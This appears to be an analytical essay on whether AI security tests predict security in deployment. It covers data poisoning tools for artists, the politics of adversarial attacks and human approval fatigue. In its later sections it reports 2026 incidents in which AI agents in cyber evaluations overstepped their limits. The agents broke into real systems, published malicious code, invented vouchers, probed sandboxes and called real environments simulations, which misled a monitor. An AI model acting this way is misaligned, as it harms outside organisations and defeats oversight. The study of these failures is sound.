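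This result depends heavily on assuming equal costs. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives *z* = *fkA*/(1 − *f* + *fk*). With *k* = 10, the robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. With *k* = 100, it can lose 48. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. The calculation therefore supports considering the deployment setting more than it supports doing without robust models.

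Their case studies are more persuasive. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a tax office's facial recognition system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, so that the office no longer has to rely on facial recognition. But they found few alternatives to a robust model for Cylance, an antivirus product. Researchers had worked out which text made it treat a file as harmless, and added that text to malicious files. Limiting access helps little, because home users, including attackers, can experiment with their own copy.

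Raff and colleagues recommend work on robustness for governments, banks and successful companies whose models other businesses build on. The clinic's model provider may well be such a company, so the advice Raff and colleagues give ordinary businesses does not excuse it from this work. Their estimates of how often attacks happen date from 2023 and rest partly on their own judgement. Many customers may also lack the staff to make these decisions. Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign people to building robust models, and a small clinic is unlikely to be better prepared.

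### How exposure changes with the setting

A model's attack success rate can stay the same while the risk changes greatly. The expected loss is the chance of at least one success multiplied by the loss a first success would cause. The table again uses independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, and adds two invented losses, a wasted appointment worth $50 and a fraudulent payment of $100,000.

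| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected loss with $50 at stake | Expected loss with $100,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | about $5 | about $9,600 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about $50 | about $100,000 |

Ten attempts against the large payment create about 190 times the expected loss of 1,000 attempts against the appointment. The customer can reduce the loss by limiting how much the assistant may pay out and how many attempts an attacker gets. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded the first time, even when they knew every component, and suggest that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to three attempts has a 3% chance of succeeding. But a clinic that accepts email from anyone would find such a limit hard to enforce, because an attacker can keep changing addresses.

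Real attempts may not be independent, and assuming they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. If one wording in 100 always works and the others never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the table suggests.

Assuming independence is even more misleading when many customers use the same model. Suppose someone sends one malicious email to each of 1,000 clinics that use the same assistant, and each email has a 1% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, about ten clinics will be compromised, and almost certainly no more than 25. If either all the clinics are vulnerable or none are, there is a 99% chance that none is compromised and a 1% chance that all are. The average is ten clinics in both cases, but a failure at all 1,000 would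 be far worse for the health service.

Safety engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues warn that even different models may share limitations if they learned from the same data. Layered safeguards can fail this way too. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Nobody can find out how many clinics share a weakness by examining only one. This is a good reason to test the shared model too, rather than judging security only in the deployment setting.

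### Where the system ends

The deployment argument has a technical version and a stronger sociotechnical one. The technical claim is that testers should assess the whole software system, including its tools, its data and the code that connects them. Evtimov and colleagues' findings support this well. The sociotechnical claim is that the assessment must also include people and institutions. Dobbe and colleagues count human agents, processes and supporting infrastructure as parts of the system. They also argue that formal methods alone can't settle what counts as safe, and that the people affected need to help decide it.

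Two clinics might run identical software with identical settings, but only one has its receptionist phone the patient on the number on record before accepting a new email address. A criminal who asks for a patient's messages to go to a new address will probably fail at that clinic and succeed at the other, and no test of the software alone can reveal this difference.

Somebody has to find out whether the receptionist makes the phone call on a busy morning, even if testers write the call down as an assumption, as a defender of the technical claim could reasonably propose. Research on passwords gives good reason to doubt it, since employees worked around security rules that did not fit their jobs. Finding out means studying people at work, so the sociotechnical claim is right at least for attacks that depend on what staff do.

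Once the receptionist is part of the system, though, it is hard to say where the system ends. The clinic's security also depends on the telephone company, the patient's email provider and the courts that punish fraud, and nobody could finish assessing all of these. Dobbe's brief on AI safety is open to this objection because it also covers elections, inequality and climate change.

The system has no natural boundary, but engineers can choose one by starting from a particular loss. Suppose the loss is that someone outside a patient's care learns when her appointments are. The assessment then has to cover the assistant, the calendar, the check on who sent an email and the receptionist's phone call, because each can determine whether a stranger gets the information and the clinic or its vendor can change it. The patient's own email account matters too, but the clinic cannot secure it, so the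 assessors record the assumption that nobody else controls it. They can leave out the insurer's finances, which don't affect this loss.

Engineers routinely draw boundaries like this, and methods of hazard analysis help them do it. In many industries they write a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. Tests of a component have boundaries too. Even the proof that nobody can forge Alice's code assumes that she and Bob have kept their key secret. If an assumption proves false, for example because criminals start taking over patients' email accounts, the assessors have to include what they left out.

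The boundary also depends on the requirement. The clinic's billing staff were trusted when the aim was to keep appointments private, but they become possible adversaries if the aim is for the insurer to pay only genuine claims. Assessors can defend a boundary once they have a requirement, but someone must first decide whose losses the requirement should prevent.

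## The case that securing a system takes sides

Scholars of national security have long argued about whose losses count. In *The concept of security*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1997) defines security as a low probability of damage to acquired values, which are things someone already has and wants to keep. The definition is incomplete until the speaker says whose security and which values are at stake. To compare policies, Baldwin adds five more questions: how much security, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. He doesn't expect anyone to answer all seven every time, but he thinks most claims about security mean little without some indication of how much security, for whom, for which values and from what threats.

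Suppose that a police force puts facial recognition cameras in a city square to find wanted robbers, and that people also hold protests there. The police and a peaceful protester might answer Baldwin's questions like this:

| Question | The police | A peaceful protester |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | Officers and the public | People who protest in the square |
| For which values? | Reliable identification of suspects | Anonymity and freedom to protest |
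| How much? | Few wanted people get past | Little chance that anyone identifies her |
| From what threats? | People who disguise their faces | Officers who want a list of protesters |
| By what means? | A model that recognises disguised faces | Masks and altered photographs |
| At what cost? | Protesters lose their anonymity | Some robbers escape |
| In what time period? | The current search | As long as anyone keeps the recordings |

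Giving either side what it wants takes away something the other side values. Testers who call the cameras secure because disguises no longer fool them have adopted the police's idea of security, perhaps without noticing.

Baldwin's analysis also limits the claim that securing a system takes sides. He thinks that whether the state's security clashes with an individual's has to be established case by case, and that the idea of security does not itself contain a contradiction. Often there is no clash. If the clinic stops strangers from reading a patient's emails, the patient, the receptionist, the clinic and the insurer all benefit. Every claim of security has a beneficiary, but securing a system takes sides only where the people it affects want incompatible things.

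### Attacks that help the people a system watches

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) ask these questions of research on attacks and defences. They quote a 2019 announcement from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", and object that it does not specify by whom.

Albert and colleagues point out that a facial recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. It receives only an image, so a defence against the robber's disguise also works against the protester's. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same kind of argument about phishing. Albert and colleagues add that the people in front of the camera often have no other way to object. Clearview AI, which collects pictures from the internet so that its customers can identify faces, required people to send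 it an image of their government ID to opt out.

Three kinds of attack could help such people. Someone could use membership inference to check whether a company had trained its facial recognition on her photograph, which may help her find out whether she can sue. A photographer could use adversarial examples to alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software does not pick out the faces. People might use model inversion to learn whether a lender's model relies on race or gender. A company that hardens its model against these attacks removes the helpful uses along with the harmful ones.

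The lending example is the least convincing. Albert and colleagues describe retrieving the lender's model, which researchers usually call model extraction rather than model inversion. An auditor may not need either attack, because she could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare the results. But she would need many pairs, so a lender that limits queries to prevent extraction would also stop her audit.

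Technique alone doesn't determine whether an attack is good or bad. Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in a model's training data, can help a woman learn that a company used her photograph without asking, but it can also expose a patient whose record was in a medical study. Although the owner of a model hardened against this attack could still let people ask about their own photographs, hardening stops people from checking without the owner's permission. This matters most when the owner refuses to offer another way.

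Albert and colleagues also describe an arms race between a surveillance state and peaceful protesters. It is a scenario, not an observed case, although they cite published research for much of the technology:

1. The state uses facial recognition to suppress a protest, and the protesters put on masks.
2. The state adopts methods for recognising partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing that confuses the software.
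3. The state turns to a toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu that can help models withstand such clothing. The protesters switch to 3D-printed glasses designed to fool the software.
4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

They concede that this may seem far-fetched. They argue that each defence makes sense as engineering, yet the sequence ends in more intrusive surveillance. The scenario does not establish that hardening causes this, because a state might adopt gait recognition even if nobody wore strange glasses. If the arms race does cause it, the protesters' evasions contribute too. The scenario more persuasively shows that the toolkit's engineers need not have had any protest in mind.

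### Changing what the system takes in

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) gives a general account of how affected people can defend themselves. It starts from what economists call negative externalities, which are harms that fall on others rather than on the business that causes them. A system's provider may not know about such a harm or may profit from it, while the people who suffer it know it well. A *protective optimization technology*, or POT, lets them act from outside the system, without the provider's cooperation.

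Suppose a provider receives inputs *x* and chooses the settings *θ* that maximise its own utility, *U*(*x*, *θ*). Outsiders cannot change *U* or set *θ*, but they may be able to replace *x* with *x′* at some cost *C*. The provider then optimises for the new inputs and chooses different settings, *θ′*. The designer of a POT looks for changes with a low *C* that lead the provider to settings with a high social benefit, *B*(*θ′*).

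A POT may eliminate a harm, reduce it, or shift it to where it does less damage. Kulynych and colleagues argue that if the provider blocks the POT, it at least exposes how much it depends on controlling the people affected.

One of their case studies is Leonia, a New Jersey town near a bridge into New York City. The navigation app Waze sent drivers through Leonia whenever the highway was busy. The town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues worked out which streets it could slow down instead, for example with speed bumps or lower speed limits. In their model, driving through town takes four minutes, so Waze diverts drivers once the highway takes longer than that, which happens when traffic there slows to about 31 mph. If the town can add 75% to the travel time on the streets it selects, drivers stay on the highway until traffic there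 falls to 19 mph. These results depend on estimated travel times and on an assumption about how Waze chooses routes.

In this calculation, *B* is 1 if Waze sends nobody through Leonia and 0 otherwise. It leaves out the drivers stuck on the highway and any neighbouring town that gets the traffic instead. Somebody has to choose which interest to protect before the calculation can find an efficient way to protect it, so the result cannot show that the choice was fair.

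The difficulty is clear from the existing practices that Kulynych and colleagues count as POTs. Uber drivers switch off their apps to push up fares. AdNauseam, a browser tool, clicks on every advertisement to flood advertising networks with false information. Doctors change the codes on insurance claims to get higher payments. Kulynych and colleagues list this as a response to the high cost of treatment, but the clinic's insurer, which already worries about false claims, would probably call it fraud.

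### Artists and image generators

Artists are using techniques of this kind against the developers and users of image generators. Anyone can fine-tune (further train) a general image model on about 20 pictures by one artist. In 2023 this took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, and the model could then produce new pictures in that artist's style.

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a free tool against style mimicry, developed at the University of Chicago with professional artists. In its threat model, the asset is the artist's style and the adversary is the "mimic" who trains a model on it, who may be a hobbyist or a company such as OpenAI or Stability AI. Accounts of data poisoning, by contrast, usually treat the model's owner as the victim.

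Glaze exploits the way image models represent a picture *x* as a list of numbers, Φ(*x*), that captures its content and style. It makes a second version of the picture, *x*_T, in a clearly different style, then searches for a small change *δ* that brings Φ(*x* + *δ*) close to Φ(*x*_T) while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. People still see nearly the same picture, but a model trained on many such pictures associates the artist with the wrong style.

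Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 artists. Over 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those had removed some of it or expected to. Many objected less to AI art than to companies taking their work without permission or payment. The researchers recruited respondents through artists' professional networks, with help from people campaigning on the issue, so the answers may not represent artists in general.

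Ninety-three percent of the artists who judged the results rated Glaze's protection as successful. The figure was 87% when an artist could protect only a quarter of the work the mimic used, and it stayed above 85% against the countermeasures Shan and colleagues tried. They warned that a future technique might defeat Glaze and expose pictures that artists had already posted.

The same laboratory's second tool, Nightshade, attacks the model more broadly. A model trained on pictures treated with Nightshade learns false associations, so a request for a dog may produce something else. The damage also spreads to related words such as "puppy" and "wolf", according to MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*. Its creators want to make training without permission costly, because developers can ignore opt-out lists. The Week's *Nightshade*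 reports more than 250,000 downloads in five days.

### How long the protection lasts

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. They asked people to choose between imitations made from protected and unprotected pictures. People would choose the imitation from protected pictures about 50% of the time if a tool did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

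The most effective attack added random noise to the protected pictures and then cleaned them with an ordinary upscaling program. Its median result across artists was above 40% for all three tools. Glaze scored 30% even when the forger did not try to remove the protection, whereas its original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues think the difference came from small changes in the training script, which an artist cannot control.

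The two studies used different judges. Shan and colleagues asked artists, who counted a poor-quality imitation as a success for Glaze. Hönig and colleagues used paid online workers because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that laypeople's opinions matter because laypeople may buy the imitations. This argument is reasonable if the artist fears losing customers, but less so if she objects to the imitation itself.

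Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets these particular attacks but cannot protect pictures that someone has already downloaded. Artists have to protect their work before they know how anyone will attack it, as did the companies whose defences Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks. Hönig and colleagues also worry that artists who trust a weak tool will post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

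Later attacks have made removal easier. For *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues used the public tools to generate their own poisoned pictures, then trained a system to recognise and subtract the changes. It detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. Glaze has a related weakness. Its changes follow patterns that recur from picture to picture, a finding that *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes to Foerster and colleagues.

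In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with a prompt such as "Denoise this image", which removed the protection of all six schemes they tried. Their user study of style imitation covered Mist rather than Glaze. More capable models removed protections better, so the artists' position is likely to get worse as image models improve.

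A smaller problem, found by Hönig and colleagues, is that protection varied greatly between artists, who had no way to check their own. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) made progress on this in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, with a method that predicts how well a given picture will be protected and warns the artist if no available setting is likely to work. The prediction applies to models trained on the protected picture, so a forger who strips the protection first may do better.

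Shawn Shan, who worked on both tools, told The Markup in *Meet Nightshade* (2023) that artists get what they wanted if companies detect poisoned pictures and leave them out of training. Detection that is 99.98% accurate could therefore help artists, but the same system can also clean the pictures, so developers can choose whether to respect an artist's refusal or override it, a choice Nightshade was supposed to take away.

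### "Protection" and "abuse"

80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* reports that OpenAI told MIT Technology Review it was making its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". Shan and colleagues, by contrast, call imitation without consent an "attack" and the artist its "victim". 80 Level takes OpenAI's remark as a sign that Glaze and Nightshade work, but it is weak evidence of that, since the spokesperson would not discuss data poisoning directly and a company may prepare for attacks that have never hurt it.

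The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents that lists the artists' campaign as an "AI Hazard". The OECD's entry, *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), bases this label on the grounds that poisoning could plausibly degrade a model's output and disrupt services. That reasonably describes Nightshade's purpose, but it counts only the possible harm to the service and its users. The OECD thus implicitly answers Baldwin's question, "for whom?", in favour of the service and its users.

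### Which attacks are justified

Criminals can use all of these techniques. Fraudsters fooled a Chinese tax office's facial recognition, and leaving such systems weak for the sake of protesters would help others do the same. Ben Zhao, who leads the Nightshade project, admits that people could misuse its method, but he told MIT Technology Review that an attacker would need thousands of poisoned pictures to do real damage to the largest models. That makes such damage by a lone vandal less likely, but thousands of pictures are not many for an organised group.

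Another objection is that such resistance bypasses lawful process. Leonia's council at least answers to its residents, whereas nobody elected the people who poison a training set. Artists can go to court, and some are. According to the University of Cambridge, in June 2025 the picture agency Getty was suing Stability AI, and Disney and Universal had just sued the image generator Midjourney. Artists may also be claiming more than the law gives them, since copyright generally protects particular works rather than a style.

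Shan and colleagues reply that legal action can take years and is hard to enforce across borders. Clearview's history partly supports them. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, notes that Australia's government determined in 2021 that the company had breached Australians' privacy. By then, Clearview had already collected images of their faces. An artist who uses Glaze also does not break into any system. She alters her own picture, and the change affects only those who train models on it. The objection about lawful process is stronger when someone gains unauthorised access to a system, though the law on such access has exceptions for researchers.

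This doesn't establish which attacks are justified. Albert and colleagues refer to attackers with a "legitimate" human rights concern but don't say who decides what is legitimate. Being affected by a system can't be enough to justify attacking it, because security cameras affect bank robbers. More useful questions are whether the attacker is defending something she is entitled to, and who else the defence harms.

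The photographer who hides protesters' faces does well on both counts. She protects their anonymity and alters only her own pictures, although the police may lose a lead if a robber was in the crowd. Doctors who falsify claim codes do badly, because they obtain money through a false statement and other policyholders may pay for it. Nightshade is harder to judge. If it works, people who never copied any artist get worse pictures from the generator. Its defenders can answer that developers can avoid the poison by using only pictures they have permission to use. The strength of that answer depends on whether artists are entitled to refuse permission, which is the issue in the lawsuits.

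Albert and colleagues' own proposals, modeled on efforts to restrain the commercial spyware industry, move the decision from the attacker to the company that sells the system. Vendors would adopt the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, investigate how customers are likely to use a system (human rights due diligence), and refuse customers with poor records. They would also refuse to help a customer harden a system where rights are at risk, as when an authoritarian government faces protesters. This is a good answer to the problem that the model cannot distinguish a protester from a robber, because a vendor can distinguish a bank from a secret police force.

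The proposals have gaps. Due diligence on customers does little to limit the spread of toolkits that anyone can download, like the one in the arms race. Albert and colleagues also want systems to log how people use them and what attacks they face, and to shut down if they detect misuse. If those logs go to the customer, a repressive government that bought the system would get a record of the people who tried to evade its cameras. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping spyware abuse.

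Choosing customers carefully also fails when one customer has both good and bad uses for a system. The police force in the city square may use the same cameras and hardened model to look for both robbers and protesters. The vendor's contract could limit searches for protesters, but somebody outside the police would have to check that officers kept to those limits.

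## Do tests before deployment predict security in use?

A test helps the people a security requirement protects only if it provides information about the system they will face. If security depends mostly on the model and its safeguards, a model that is more secure than others in testing should also be more secure than them in a clinic, a bank or a software company. But if the deployment setting matters most, the same model's security should vary widely from place to place, and the ranking of models may change too.

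The rate of successful attacks can change between testing and use without changing which model is more secure. Suppose attackers succeed against model A 2% of the time in testing and 20% in use, and against model B 4% and 40% of the time. Attacks succeed ten times as often in use, but A is more secure than B in both settings. A customer could use the test ranking to choose between the models, but she would still have to find out whether A is secure enough for her purposes. If B did better than A in use, the ranking would mislead her.

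### What attackers do to systems in use

Much research on fooling machine-learning models assumes that attackers compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the model's output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack.

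*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on this finding and gives reasons for it in one field, detecting intruders on computer networks. Intruders can't see inside the deployed model, outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. A model that does well against gradient attacks in a laboratory may therefore have no advantage against real intruders. Anyone can query a chatbot, but attackers don't need gradients there either, as FAR.AI's text prompts showed.

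Attacks that nobody notices are harder to count. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies leave their models undefended. Almost none had tested a model against an adversary before releasing it, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards. Several thought of machine learning and security as completely separate fields. Companies often hadn't made clear who was responsible for defending a model, and their machine-learning and security teams had little contact.

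Mink and colleagues looked for reasons but did not try to measure how common each one is. They recruited through a freelancing platform, and many participants worked on tasks like sales forecasting, where an attacker may have little to gain. Some participants' companies may have had good reason not to worry, if outsiders had little access to their models. But a company that never looks for attacks will rarely find any, so the absence of known gradient attackers is weaker evidence than it sounds.

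*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an IBM report in which incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches. Attackers may have become more successful, or more organisations may simply have models to attack. Incident databases are also hard to interpret. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 AI vendors, but journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, so famous products probably attract more of them. Researchers are now working on how to report incidents in which someone compromises an agent, the subject of *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). To rank models using such reports, people would also need to know how much each model was used, and for what.

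Some attackers bypass the model. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI models. According to *Governing at Machine Speed*, they collected credentials from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed. Choosing the model with the best score against jailbreaks would not have made a customer safer, because the attackers never had to fool a model. This supports the technical version of the deployment argument, that testers should assess the whole software system.

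### People who approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before doing something risky. How well this works depends on the person, so testing the model alone can't measure it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace these requests on several plans with an automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" the requests caused, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

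Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

Users who approve 97% of commands aren't necessarily careless, since a perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", a classifier Anthropic built to review commands in place of the user, blocked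 89% of the same commands.

In this study, the testers rarely caught the classifier's mistakes. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 commands, missing 116. Only six testers rejected a command that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed.

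The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer who could lose a live database. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Its data from real use also favor auto mode, but less conclusively. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

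Adversaries can also attack the person overseeing an AI system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, presents a threat model for such attacks. It maps everything that reaches the overseer: complaints from users, operating data from the AI, advice from supporting software, instructions from superiors and guidelines from an advisory board. An attacker could forge or alter any of these.

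Ditz and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer must understand the system and the consequences of intervening, have the power to intervene, control her own actions, and have the right intentions. An attacker can undermine each condition. Manipulated explanations of the AI's output can give her a false understanding, and an attack that cuts her connection removes her power to intervene. Threats take away her control over her actions, and a bribe changes her intentions.

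Suppose the clinic's receptionist has to approve every appointment change the assistant proposes. Someone who wants her to approve a forged one could first send dozens of ordinary requests and wait until she approves them out of habit. This might work, given the drop from 17% to 5%, although nobody in Anthropic's study was trying to wear the testers down. The clinic's security would then depend partly on how many requests she handles in a morning, which the model provider cannot test.

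### What went wrong in the 2026 tests

In July 2026, AI developers and testers discovered that some of their security tests had led to attacks on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to find hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

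Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models, but it revised this judgement in a later assessment that added a fourth incident. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as part of the exercise, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem. The institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

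AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which is why Willison finds the outcome unsurprising. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. AISI confirms that it had not told the agents to avoid tricking people. But even if the agents kept to AISI's rules, GitHub, which hosts the software project and never agreed to take part in the test, confirmed that some of their actions violated its terms of service.

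All of this favours the setting view, since the same models could not have reached the maintainer without an internet connection. But different models behaved very differently in the same setting. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 also had more runs, and one run can contain several actions, so the share of runs in which something went wrong is a fairer comparison.

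| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible within its intended limits. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often, the error would explain part of the gap, although AISI says that some agents overstepped even with correct instructions.

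The two organisations' figures can't be compared directly. Ten runs in 122 is almost 2,000 times the rate of six in 141,006, but Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments separate the model's influence from the setting's better than the incidents do. Anthropic replayed parts of a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, changing what the model saw while keeping its weights the same. In the unaltered version, the model accessed or attacked the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

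Mythos 5 responded less to its surroundings. In replays of its own incident, stronger hints that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The experimenters gave the two models different hints, which limits the comparison, but the results suggest that a precaution that works with one model may fail with another.

Safeguards also varied in performance. The auto mode classifier, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the permission study, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the actions of the third model, an internal research model, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier is told to allow. These percentages include harmless actions, so they are not strictly comparable with the 89%. A different monitor,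 which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. In that reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the environment a simulation, which suggests that automated overseers can be as easy to mislead as human ones.

### Whether the rankings hold

Anthropic also ran eight of its production models through three simulated scenarios. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise that no model could solve within the permitted limits. The second gave the models coding tasks that they could not finish without probing the boundary of a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. The third was a simplified version of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No production model attacked the simulated Hugging Face. The table gives the share of runs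 with a severely harmful action in the first scenario and with an attempt to cross the boundary in the second.

| Model | Capture the flag | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The models' order in one column does not predict their order in the other. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is exactly zero. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but had the third-worst result in capture the flag. Mythos 5 did badly in both, so testing may still identify an extreme case. In its text, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst throughout, although Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the sandbox scenario.

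These results cover harm caused by the agents themselves rather than by outside attackers, and all the models come from one company. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking. The models also often identified the scenarios as tests. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that the environment, or the people in it, was fake. It is hard to know what the same model would do if it believed the situation was real. Deployment does not remove this problem, since Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation.

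Anthropic's tests before release did not predict misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. It has now added such tests, but considers it an open research problem to build evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment.

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test that gives the model view more support. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With the permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against Anthropic's latest models. With each company's automatic reviewer on, the rates were 5.83% and zero. The reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than two thirds, but attacks still succeeded more often against it than against Anthropic's models.

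Each model ran in its own maker's coding software, so the result may partly reflect differences in the software. OpenAI has also updated its reviewer since the test. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which measured jailbreaks, did not distinguish Claude from GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that a ranking is more likely to hold when permissions change within the same kind of task than when the task or threat changes. If so, rankings would be useful to a company choosing between coding agents, but much less useful to a clinic whose assistant does something nobody has tested.

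### A study that could settle the question

A better answer would come from a study that puts several models in several real deployment settings, with every model in every setting. Let *y*_ms be the share of attacks that succeed against model *m* in setting *s*. Statisticians would divide it up like this:

*y*_ms = *μ* + *a*_m + *b*_s + *c*_ms + *e*_ms

Here *μ* is the overall average, and *a*_m is the model's average difference from it across all settings. The term *b*_s is the effect of the setting on all models alike, *c*_ms is the extra effect of combining a particular model with a particular setting, and *e*_ms is random variation. If the model view is right, *a* should differ widely between models and *c* should be small. If *b* varies a lot but *c* is small, customers can trust the ranking of models but have to assess their own level of risk. If *c* is large, the ranking may be wrong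 for their setting.

The settings might include clinics, law firms and software companies, with their usual tools and staff. Each would state its security requirement before the study began. Attackers would have the same budget in every setting and could adapt to what they saw. The software around the models would stay as similar as possible. The researchers would also give each model a standard test before release, then check how well its score predicted the results in each setting.

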